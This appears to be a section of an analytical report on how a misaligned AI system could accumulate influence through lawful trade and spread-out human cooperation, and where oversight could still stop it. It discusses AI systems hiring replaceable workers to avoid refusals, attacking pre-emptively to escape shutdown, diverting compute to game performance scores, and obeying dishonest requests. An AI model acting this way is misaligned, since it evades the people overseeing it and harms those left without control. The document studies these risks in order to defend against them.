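In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let people choose between saving a mouse's life and receiving money. About 46% of those who decided alone let the mouse die for €10. Other participants were paired as seller and buyer to bargain over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 72% of the sellers in these pairs were willing to give up the mouse, as were 76% of sellers in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

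The market may not explain all of this difference. People who decided alone made one choice, while the traders bargained repeatedly, so they had more chances to give in.

About a quarter of participants refused whatever the experiment offered. *Markets Tempt* quotes the paper as finding that 27.1% of people deciding alone would not accept even €50, and that 22.2% of traders in pairs and 24.1% in the larger market never traded. An AI system that needed couriers could manage without such people. Each participant also had only one mouse's life to trade, whereas a willing courier can take hundreds of jobs and so make up for those who refuse.

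### When one acceptance is enough

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested the excuse that someone else will do it. All 252 participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Then 124 of them decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. The other 128 were put in groups of eight, and each decided whether to take €10 without knowing what the others chose. If even one person took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed.

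The share who took the money was 46.0% among people deciding alone and 58.6% in the groups. Every group lost its mice.

The rule, more than the change in behaviour, explains the deaths. If people in groups refused at the same 54% rate as people deciding alone, the chance that all eight members of a group would refuse is 0.54⁸, or about 0.7%. Almost all the mice would therefore have died even if being in a group had changed nobody's decision.

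Falk and colleagues explain the change in behaviour with a simple model. Let c be how much a person minds the death of the eight mice, measured in units of €10, and let p be the chance that the other seven all refuse. Her own refusal saves the mice only if they do, so she takes the money when:

p × c ≤ 1

Someone who would want at least €50 to kill the mice by herself has a c of 5. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone else will refuse, taking the €10 has an expected moral cost of €25, so she turns it down. If she thinks the chance is 10%, the expected cost is only €5, so she takes the money.

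Participants' beliefs mostly fitted this model. The less likely they thought it was that their choice would decide the outcome, the more often they took the money. But 17.9% of those who were certain they couldn't save the mice still refused the money. They may have been following a rule against killing, as Falk and colleagues suggest, or some may have misunderstood.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People deciding alone chose between keeping €10 and giving the charity €15. In the groups, the charity received €120 only if all eight members gave up their €10. In some groups the members chose at the same time, and in others they chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. Everyone in the groups, and 79 of the 121 people who decided alone, then unexpectedly had to choose again.

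| Share who kept the money | Alone | Group, same time | Group, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| Second round | About 40% | 70.8% | 86.3% |

In the first round, among groups whose members chose in turn, 32% of people kept the money when the donation was still intact, compared with 95% when somebody had already destroyed it.

Some of the initial restraint came from people overestimating how much their choice mattered. First movers on average put their chance of being decisive at 31.3%, but those who gave up the money saved the donation in only two of 17 cases. In the second round, 76.7% of first movers kept the money, up from 43.3% in the first. A courier could learn even faster that refusing rarely changes the outcome, by turning down a job and seeing it disappear from the app a minute later.

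The participants were mainly students in Bonn, and the harm they could cause, the death of a mouse, was much more vivid than anything a courier would see. A distant risk of losing control of an AI system is far more serious, but it may trouble people less when they decide whether to deliver a parcel.

Dividing a decision can also help those who refuse, if everyone has to agree before anything happens. Suppose a permit needs approval from five officials, and 18% would refuse on principle, roughly the share who did so in the mouse experiment when refusing seemed pointless. If they decide independently, the chance that all five approve is 0.82⁵, or about 37%. Officials may be more or less scrupulous than the students in that experiment, but the AI system could not simply recruit replacements for those who refuse.

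### Instructions from an AI

People may be more willing to refuse an AI than a human. In four experiments with 1,701 participants, people consistently followed fewer unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including when real money was at stake. One reason seems to be that they saw the AI as having less of a mind. This is evidence against the trade scenario, at least for workers who know their client is an AI.

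However, people may resist an AI's instructions whether or not they are unethical. People also follow ethical recommendations less when they come from an AI, according to *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (2024), because they worry less about how it will judge them. If AIs have less authority over people, this will be a bigger obstacle for an AI supervisor that relies on obedience than for an AI client that pays for each job. The instructions in the first set of experiments were also plainly unethical, whereas a courier asked to deliver a parcel has nothing to object to.

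### Offers that people never see

If people let AI agents decide which offers to accept, they might never see an offer that would have troubled them. For example, a hosting firm could let an agent approve new customers, and a freelancer could let one choose her jobs.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people behave when they hand over a task like this. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make more by lying. Some reported the results themselves, and others had a machine do it. The share who were honest depended on how they gave the machine its instructions:

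| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train it | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted every setting except "maximize accuracy" as at least partial cheating. Someone who chose a setting one notch away from it may not have thought of this as lying. This ambiguity also makes the result relevant, because a freelancer can tell her agent to find the best-paid work without having to say that she doesn't care who the client is.

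The agent might also refuse less often than she would. Köbis and colleagues had other participants write instructions for human and machine agents, then compared how the agents responded. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that humans carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while the language model GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a second task, under-reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The humans who refused did so even though obeying would have earned them a bonus.

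GPT-4 and the three other models in the study are long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The study's tests of safeguards may be more useful. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about honesty. Köbis and colleagues found this discouraging because somebody would have to write a separate ban for every task. A hosting firm could easily tell its agent to reject a named customer, but only after learning that the customer was a problem.

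A larger firm might hand its decisions to a team of agents, which would divide responsibility again. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. That would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents could not meet both targets and had to decide which mattered more.

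When Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, worked in teams, its programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from a single test.

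Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing sick patients, or try to fix it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to about 4. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review one another's work. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. These results come only from Anthropic's models, and other companies' models might behave differently.

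They suggest that a hosting firm would do better to put one person or agent in charge of approving large customers than to ask everyone to be alert. This would be much harder to do across all the AI system's suppliers, because nobody has authority over thirty firms in a dozen countries.

### Who is liable

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers what would happen, mainly under UK law, if an AI agent hired people to carry out parts of a crime. In one example, an agent helping to plan a terrorist attack pays different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a sporting event will take place, and buy tickets to it. Each task is legal, and someone who did only one of them would not know about the plan.

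The law calls such a person an innocent agent, meaning someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime. In an old English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know about the poison and gave the apple to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of murder.

Responsibility therefore normally passes up to whoever planned the crime, but an AI planner cannot be held responsible, because it is not a legal person and the law does not recognise it as capable of criminal intent. In Krook's example of misalignment, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, so Krook concludes that neither would be liable. The hired workers would be liable only if they knew what they were involved in. Krook calls this a responsibility gap,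 a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker would each be liable in five such scenarios, which makes 20 cases. Only one party is clearly liable, a user who deliberately has an agent commit a crime. In ten cases liability depends on facts such as knowledge or negligence, and in the other nine the party is not liable. But five of those nine are the AI agent, counted once per scenario, so the tally makes the gap in liability look larger than it is.

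A developer is most exposed to liability if it foresaw that its product could commit a crime and did nothing to prevent it. It has a better defence if it built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got around them.

The rule for workers comes from *Johnson v Youden* (1950), which held that an accomplice must know the "essential matters" that make the act a crime. Deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowing it, so a worker who suspects something and chooses not to ask could still be liable. The ignorance that makes people easy to hire in the silent case also protects them from prosecution, provided they suspect nothing.

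The gap is even wider in the trade scenario, because nobody in it commits a crime. Even a courier who knew everything about the AI system would not become an accomplice by making a lawful delivery. Prosecutors could charge her only if lawmakers created an offence, such as supplying an AI system after a regulator has ordered its suppliers to stop.

Krook proposes more use of strict liability, which makes people responsible for harm even if they didn't intend it and weren't careless. Users and workers would be strictly liable where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge. One model for users is the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which keepers of dangerous animals can be liable for the damage the animals do, even if the keepers were careful. Developers would be strictly liable for risks to society as a whole, much as chemical manufacturers can be for pollution. Krook also proposes an offence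 of knowingly bypassing an AI model's safeguards, and expects that courts may come to require workers to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents.

Krook acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with animals. An AI agent may never have done anything dangerous, so its user would have had no reason to expect trouble. The owner of the online shops in the trade scenario could truthfully say this, since the system had run them profitably for two years.

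### A price on the act

An AI system that hires thousands of people can choose those with the fewest scruples, but strict liability could still make them more expensive to hire, because they would risk a fine. The fine also depends on what each person did, and in Dal Bó's model, tying the cost to individual actions is what stops influence from being almost free. Anyone who took the job would owe the fine even if someone else would otherwise have taken it.

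In the example of the 1,000 signatures, the AI system could buy each signature for $0.11, or $110 in total, and cause $100,000 of damage. Suppose signing carried a $1,000 fine and signers had a 2% chance of getting caught. A selfish person would then want about $20 more to sign, and the total price would rise to $20,110. If the chance of getting caught were 10%, the total price would be $100,110, slightly more than the damage.

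This assumes that people can tell which forms carry the risk. A courier who can't tell a misaligned system's parcels from anyone else's would see the fine as a general hazard of delivery work. She might charge all her clients a little more, and the system would pay no more than the others. A fine for supplying a client on a public list would avoid this problem, because she could check the list before accepting a job.

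Liability should also work better on hosting firms, landlords and company directors, who sign long contracts and have time to find out who controls a customer. But Krook warns that when an AI agent's user is anonymous, the workers may be the only people the police can identify, which would give the authorities a strong incentive to find a way to hold them responsible. The punishment would then fall mostly on the people who knew least about the system and were easiest for it to replace.

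## Whether trade restrains a misaligned system

Some lawyers and economists see lawful trade as a protection against misaligned AI. An AI system that can buy what it wants has less reason to steal it, since theft might fail and a violent struggle could destroy what it wants. A system that sells to people and relies on courts to make them pay also has a reason to want prosperous customers and working courts. It might want those courts to protect the weak, since newer AI systems will one day overtake it. On this view, people can live with a system without first giving it the right values, just as they can trade with strangers who want different things from life.

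This argument shares the trade scenario's second premise, that each person does better by trading with the system, but its conclusion is much more hopeful.

### A game between people and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Their proposal concerns moderately powerful systems, which people cannot reliably control but could still defeat in a fight.

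Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds its system misaligned will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts will support the developer. A system that expects this has a reason to disable people first. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with invented payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
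| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the example of the 1,000 signatures. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000.

Promising not to delete the AI would not reliably solve the problem. People could still make it work for them, but they would have to let it have more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. They could do both only if they had more than 4,000 to divide. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people would gain by breaking it.

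Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Courts could not enforce a contract not to attack, since the winner might destroy the courts, but they can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine formula in exchange for computing time. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

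Salib and Goldstein support this with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these conflicts was likely to become far more capable than the other within a few years, and much of the worry about AI is that it could outgrow humans that quickly.

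The model also depends on the AI's patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of bargains needed to make peace better than attack. In their example, it could mean that no number of bargains is enough. If each bargain counts for a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. An AI that saw even a 0.1% chance of its trade ending before each new bargain would do better to attack. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are invented, but a system that expects its developers to shut it down soon has little reason to protect its future trade.

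It would also need to trust people. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with contracts, an AI that expects an attack does better to attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run. It then makes sense for a side to choose peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If peace is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, partly because giving up some control over a weak system would be a sacrifice that showed good faith.

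### Rivals, monopoly and credit

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers a system that cares nothing about people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. The system may be too strong for anyone to punish. It buys the zinc as long as a government can punish theft and doing so leaves people better off than tolerating it. Thompson then removes this protection and examines three cases.

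With rivals, there are several equally strong systems, each able to take what it likes in its own area. People can move some of their production to another area, so a system that takes everything this year will find less to take next year. A patient system therefore only skims some of the zinc. With a monopoly, people have nowhere to go, but they will produce less if the system keeps taking everything. A patient monopolist therefore taxes them. The condition for restraint is the same in both cases:

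δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the system gains by taking everything once, s is what it can then take in each later period, and T is what it gets each period by taking a moderate share instead. The patience factor, δ, is how much the next period counts compared with this one. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the system holds back as long as δ is at least 0.5.

In the credit case, the system has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the system is patient enough to wait for delivery, it then pays in advance for zinc they have not yet made. Otherwise it ignores them.

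| | Patient system | Impatient system |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Skims, and people lose a little each period | Takes everything once, then people flee and lose less |
| Monopoly | Taxes, and people lose a little each period | Takes everything, in every period |
| Credit | Pays in advance, and people get their highest payoff | Ignores people, who live at subsistence level |

Thompson describes people's welfare as getting progressively worse across the cases, but the model's payoffs don't follow that order. If the system is patient, people lose as much when it has rivals as when it has a monopoly, and in the credit case they do as well as when a government can punish theft. Rivals make people better off only if the system is impatient. The payoffs only rank outcomes, so comparisons between the cases are rough, but they give no reason to think the credit case is the worst.

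In the model, trade itself plays a smaller role than it would have to for the hopeful argument to hold. In the first two cases the system never trades, because taking without paying is always more profitable. It trades only if a government can punish theft or if the goods do not exist yet.

Thompson concludes more broadly that complete confiscation happens only if there is no credible punishment, there is no way to leave, and the system is impatient. But avoiding complete confiscation is a low standard. Thompson acknowledges that a patient AI system could enslave people and still give them food, healthcare and education because these would make them more productive.

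### How long an AI system would need people

Both arguments assume that people have something the system wants. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep this true even after AI systems become better than people at every job. They imagine Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Although Alice is faster, she hires Betty because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost billing.

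An AI system that wanted only to find prime numbers could hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason. It might be better at the maintenance than they are, but doing the work itself would use computing time it could spend on primes.

Trade restrains a misaligned system only if the system is short of something that people do not need. Suppose a robot would use 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity on a repair, while a person doing the same job would need 20 for food, heating and transport. If the system has plenty of electricity but too few chips, it may still prefer to hire the person and save the computing time. If it is short of electricity, hiring the person uses ten times as much electricity as using the robot. Salib and Goldstein accept that the system would then have an incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

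Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. It means some price exists at which both sides gain, but the most a system would pay for an hour of human work could be less than the cost of staying alive. Salib and Goldstein are right that human labour may stay valuable for longer than people expect, and that it may perhaps be very well paid. But nobody knows which resource will be scarce for future AI systems, so it would be risky to rely on the value of human labour for protection.

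The retired accountants in the trade scenario are useful because the law requires a human signature, not because of their skills. Better robots would not change this, but a change in the law would. If AI systems could hold property and sign contracts themselves, as Salib and Goldstein propose, the accountants would have less to sell. But the system would have to use its own name, which could make its purchases easier to trace.

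Salib and Goldstein recognise that rights could also increase the danger if a moderately powerful system used its income to become so powerful that it had nothing to fear from people or gain by trading with them. They think rights would still reduce the risk overall. In their model, a moderately powerful system without rights attacks almost at once, so at worst, rights would delay a fight and make it harder for people to win. The argument is much weaker if people could have kept control of the system by ordinary means, because rights might then create a conflict that would not otherwise have happened.

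### Costs to people outside the bargain

Salib and Goldstein treat "humans" as a single player, as theories of war often do with countries. That simplification is reasonable for studying war, but it removes the central problem of the trade scenario. In the signature example, each $50 payment brings $100 of harm, so a single player representing all 1,000 people would refuse, but the 1,000 people, deciding separately, all sign. A bargain can therefore benefit both parties without benefiting people as a whole.

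The right to sue would help only if the injured people could use it too. Each signature costs any one person ten cents, far too little to justify a lawsuit, and a court might not recognise a slight increase in an AI system's influence as damage.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies a similar externality across a whole economy. In the paper, each firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses some of it for the firm's business and diverts the rest to something the owner does not value, such as scoring well on a performance test. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

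The agent chooses how much to divert in order to maximise:

m × profit + score

Here m is the share of profit that the agent expects to survive a possible disaster. Without that risk, m would be 1.

Falling wages partly restrain diversion. When agents everywhere divert more, workers have less useful computing to work with, so firms want fewer workers at the current wage. The number of workers is fixed in the model, so the wage falls until firms employ all of them. Cheaper labour raises the profit from each additional unit of useful computing, which gives each agent a reason to divert less. Workers bear part of the cost of this restraint through lower pay.

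Diversion also makes a common loss more likely. An agent's unauthorised activity might damage other firms, or a failure might spread through systems that many firms share. The loss destroys part of every firm's output but does not change the agents' scores. As it becomes more likely, m falls, so useful work becomes less valuable to an agent relative to a good score. The agent then diverts more, which raises the risk further.

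The two forces can leave the economy in very different places. In Pinter's illustration, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, agents might divert about 3% of their capacity or about 87%. Pinter's formulas and parameters give these approximate figures for the two outcomes:

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of the common loss | 14% | 99% |
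| Share of profit expected to survive (m) | 86% | 2% |
| Profit from a little more useful work, before the loss | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| The same profit, allowing for the loss | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In the high-diversion outcome, useful computing is so scarce that adding a little more is five times as profitable as in the low-diversion outcome. That profit would draw agents back to useful work, but they expect the common loss to wipe out almost all of it, so they keep diverting. Either outcome can prove to be what agents expected, because they have reason to do useful work when they expect little diversion and to divert when they expect a lot. A third equilibrium, at about 35% diversion, is unstable because small errors in agents' expectations would grow.

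Firms decide how much computing capacity to install much as the 1,000 people decide whether to sign. Each firm allows for the chance that a common loss will destroy its profits, but ignores its own effect on that chance because the effect is so small. In one of Pinter's examples, firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people.

In an economy with two sectors, Pinter finds an exception to the argument for a general tax on AI capacity. Suppose one sector makes devices and the other makes software for them. More AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. This can draw software agents back to useful work and reduce diversion overall. The right policy may therefore differ between industries.

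The model's estimates of present-day risk are very tentative. Pinter had no direct measurements of how strongly agents prefer their scores to profits, so Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible figures. Their central answers implied a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion, but more pessimistic answers implied much larger losses. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory. The results are weak evidence that the danger is small, because the AI models were guessing and a misaligned one might have a reason to understate the problem.

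Price discipline also works only if the agent values its firm's profit. The system in the trade scenario values the online shops' profit at first, because that profit pays for the servers. As its other companies begin to earn money, it could let the shops decline and lose little.

### Who enforces the rules

Salib and Goldstein rely on courts as well as trade for protection. Under their proposal, AI systems' new rights would come with duties, such as not investing in weapons or political influence and not improving their own abilities without human oversight. A system that owns property could lose it for breaking these rules, whereas one that already expects to be shut down has little to lose. Because a violation might not have caused any harm yet, Salib and Goldstein recommend basing the penalty on how much the violation would help the system escape control.

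This answers part of the objection that a rich AI system could pay to have the rules changed. A court could fine a system that paid for lobbying, if an investigator could trace the money. It would be harder to object to a town that changed its own planning rules to keep its largest taxpayer, because the system might not have asked for the change and the councillors would have a sincere reason to make it.

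Thompson's model can represent the same difficulty. A threat to punish the system is credible only while punishing it would cost people less than tolerating what it does. Suppose tolerating its behaviour would cost a town $5 million, and shutting it down would cost $2 million in lost taxes and jobs. The town would shut it down. If the town came to depend on the system so much that shutting it down would cost $8 million, it would tolerate the same harm. Trade can restrain a system by giving it something to lose, but it restrains people in the same way, so the outcome depends on which side can more easily do without the other.

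Salib and Goldstein consider the related worry that rights, once granted, would be hard to take back. They expect people would unite to override those rights after a frightening event, such as a failed takeover attempt. That seems plausible after an attack, but the trade scenario involves only an announcement by the developers.

Supporters of AI rights also disagree about how much control people should keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would have reasons to stay loyal if it had legal personhood and an inalienable right to own its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computers it needs to exist. The law would also protect such systems from one another, which would give them another reason to support it. But that right would prevent people from switching off a system that broke the law, which is the most direct way to stop it. *AI Rights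 with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by arguing that a system could have rights and people could still switch it off after due process, since human rights often conflict and the law has procedures for resolving those conflicts.

A lawful off-switch would solve only part of the problem in the trade scenario. The owner always had the right to close the shops, but eventually closing them no longer stopped the system. Due process could also take months, during which the system could sign more leases.

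### Whether a peaceful loss of influence is a harm

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone could predict what would happen. Barnett (2024), in a post also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, welcomed Salib and Goldstein's paper as matching "many of my own thoughts about AI governance". Barnett finds AI systems that gain power through voluntary trade far less objectionable than ones that seize it. In Barnett's view, people could live comfortably on their investments and legal entitlements, and a future in which beings with different preferences held most of the influence could still be good, so not every transfer of power to AI should count as a catastrophe.

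In the original signature example, the 1,000 people sign voluntarily and all end up worse off. Someone who cares only about people's welfare should call that a harm, even though nobody was forced to sign. If every signature cost each person only $0.04, they would all end up $10 better off, but the AI system would still gain the influence. If that $0.04 covers everything people will ever lose as a result, including any value they place on governing themselves, it is hard to say what harm remains.

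In practice, nobody could calculate that figure in advance. People who had given up their influence would depend on the system, or on whoever still controlled it, to keep treating them well. An extra $10 is poor compensation if they can no longer object when the terms change. This is one reason writers on gradual disempowerment worry about people losing their say even while they grow richer.

Consent in a voluntary trade is also incomplete. In the silent case, a courier who agrees to deliver a parcel consents to the delivery but not to increasing an AI system's influence. Even in the strict case, she consents only to her own contribution. Her neighbours have not agreed to bear the effects, and neither have children who will grow up under whatever arrangement results.

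Ordinary trade also affects outsiders, and they do not usually demand a vote on it. When a large company gains influence over a town, its neighbours may dislike the change without having a right to prevent it. A defender of peaceful AI influence can fairly ask why an AI system should face a stricter rule. One answer is that people can usually regain influence from a company, through competition, regulation or the deaths of its owners. An AI system has no natural lifespan, so a bad bargain with one could last much longer, though Thompson finds the lack of a lifespan reassuring because it should make the system patient.

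MIRI's essay *Takeover Not Required* predicts that people will hand over control willingly, and Barnett would count that willingness strongly in favour of the result. It should count for more if people can still change their minds. A town that knowingly rents land to an AI system for ten years can correct that choice if it can afford not to renew the lease. If the town could no longer pay its teachers without the system, agreeing to a second lease would be much weaker evidence that it was content with the first.

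## Oversight points that still work when cooperation is spread out

The fourth premise of the trade scenario is that nobody who sees enough to object can stop the AI system. A town that depends on the taxes the system pays can hardly afford to stop it, and a courier who refuses a job stops only one delivery. But the system's payments pass through banks, its job offers may appear on hiring sites, and its software runs on somebody's computers. The premise fails if any of these is a working oversight point, a place where someone can both notice the activity and stop it.

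### Four criteria

An oversight point works best when few parties control it, since one bank can act faster than thirty hosting firms can agree. The parties in control need to see many of the system's tasks together, because a single delivery looks like any other. The system must not be able to replace them easily. They should also lose something if they fail to investigate, because a hosting firm that earns a monthly fee from the system and faces no penalty has good reason not to investigate.

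A few overseers that the system cannot replace can stop it far more reliably than many that it can, even if each of the few is less likely to refuse. Suppose each of the thirty hosting firms is 90% likely to drop the system when asked, they decide independently, and any one of them is enough to keep it running. The chance that all thirty drop it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Now suppose the system can't operate without one particular bank, power company and planning office, and each is independently 50% likely to refuse. The chance that at least one refuses, which would stop the system, is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

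Hosting firms are a more promising oversight point if a court order or bad publicity would lead them all to drop the system at once than if each firm decides independently. Even if one firm kept hosting the system, that firm might be too small to run all of it.

The main candidates compare roughly like this:

| Holder | Few hold it | Sees many tasks together | Hard to replace | Loses by looking away |
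|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single workers | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Whistleblowers | Varies | Sometimes | Yes | No, and may lose by speaking |
| Hiring platforms | Partly | Yes, on their own site | Partly | Little |
| Payment firms | Card networks, yes | Payments, but not their purpose | Partly | Only if penalties apply |
| Owners and account holders | One owner, many directors | The owner, partly | The owner, at first | If liable |
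| Hosting and computing providers | No | Only the computing | Partly | Little |
| The developer | Yes | If it runs the model | If it runs the model | Partly |
| Workers' organisations | Partly | If members share records | Partly | If members care |
| Regulators | Yes | If firms must report | Yes | Weakly |

### Workers and whistleblowers

A single worker meets none of the criteria, but spreading the work over thousands of people exposes the system to thousands of potential witnesses. If each of 5,000 suppliers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing something odd and reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be above 99%. That report would probably concern one strange delivery, though, and would achieve little unless it reached somebody who could connect it with other reports.

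A whistleblower usually has a wider view. She might be an engineer at the developer who has seen worrying test results, or an accountant who notices that several companies she works for rent warehouses for the same client. Once she reveals what she knows, the system cannot undo that by hiring someone else. But she may lose a job or a steady fee by speaking up, and she loses nothing by keeping quiet.

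California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes it less risky for some people to report concerns. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if nobody has broken the law, which makes it useful in a scenario that involves no lawbreaking.

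But it covers the developer's staff and not the accountant, who might respond better to a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. A similar scheme would need fines to fund its rewards, and the trade scenario involves no offence that could be fined.

### Screening on hiring platforms

In their study of the hiring site RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar tested automatic screening by writing seven simple rules and applying them to the 303 listings they had collected. The rules included checks for requests to create accounts, shared login details, requests for secrecy, and payment or contact outside the site. The rule that flagged the most listings, 35, checked for many places offered at a low price.

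Together the rules flagged 52 listings. Mehta and Deshkumar had judged 51 of these abusive, so there was only one false alarm.

The score is less impressive than it looks because the pair wrote the rules after reading and labelling the listings, then tested them on the same listings. They also re-examined two borderline listings that the rules had caught and counted both as abusive. The test shows that seven rules can describe the abuse on one site during its first weeks. Testing whether they catch new abuse would require new listings and judges who had not seen the rules. None of the seven specifically targets reconnaissance, the largest class of abuse in the study.

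Even excellent rules of this kind would miss the trade scenario, because they check the text of one listing for signs of abuse, and "Repair two diesel generators at this address for £300" contains none.

The site knows which account posted each job, so it can review an account's jobs together. Using only public data, Mehta and Deshkumar found an account that had posted 20 jobs under three names. They also linked at least seven jobs to one automated system, which paid people to phone an organisation and collected the answers without a person reading them. They propose limits on how quickly an account can post, human approval for large or expensive jobs, and accurate labels on jobs posted by a program. A limit on each client's total purchases would be more useful against a misaligned system, because it would not depend on any single job looking suspicious.

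RentAHuman had little reason to impose such a limit, since its business is letting AI agents hire people. It seemed to have no moderation during the study, and requests for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up until they ended. An electrician is also easy to find without a marketplace.

### Following the money

Payment firms have a better record, mostly from the fight against email spam. For a study published in 2011, researchers placed orders with sellers of medicines, replica watches and pirated software that advertised through spam, then traced the card payments. Just three banks handled payments for the sites behind more than 95% of the spam emails in the study (a share of advertising, not revenue). The sellers' web addresses and servers were much easier to replace than their banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that a new web address cost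 a few dollars and took minutes. Replacing a bank could take weeks, and the seller might lose hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old bank had withheld to cover refunds.

The banks also had something to lose. When a customer pays by card, the money goes from the customer's bank, through a network such as Visa, to the seller's bank. The seller's bank has to cover refunds if the seller disappears, and Visa can fine it or stop it from serving merchants.

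Trademark owners used this to put pressure on the banks. Krebs on Security (2012) describes how the researchers submitted their test purchases to an anti-counterfeiting organisation's database, which several companies then used to complain to Visa. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks over about two years and completed 429 purchases. Each time a network stopped using an account, they looked at what happened to their next order:

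| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. But the share of sellers that stopped taking payments altogether was almost the same with or without a complaint, and the small difference could be due to chance.

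The two trades differed in a way the averages don't show. Among software sellers, 6 of 16 accounts with a complaint were followed by no further successful order, compared with 8 of 44 without one. Among pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints apparently did not make a complete stop more likely. The numbers are small, but messages on the sellers' own forums fit them. One participant in the pirated software trade wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", and a week later reported that all the networks had closed.

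McCoy and colleagues attribute this to persistence. One software company targeted every network that sold its products and complained about each new account as it appeared. The campaign against the pharmacies was less thorough, and their business was larger and more profitable. Many of the pharmacies survived, though with higher costs and fewer completed sales.

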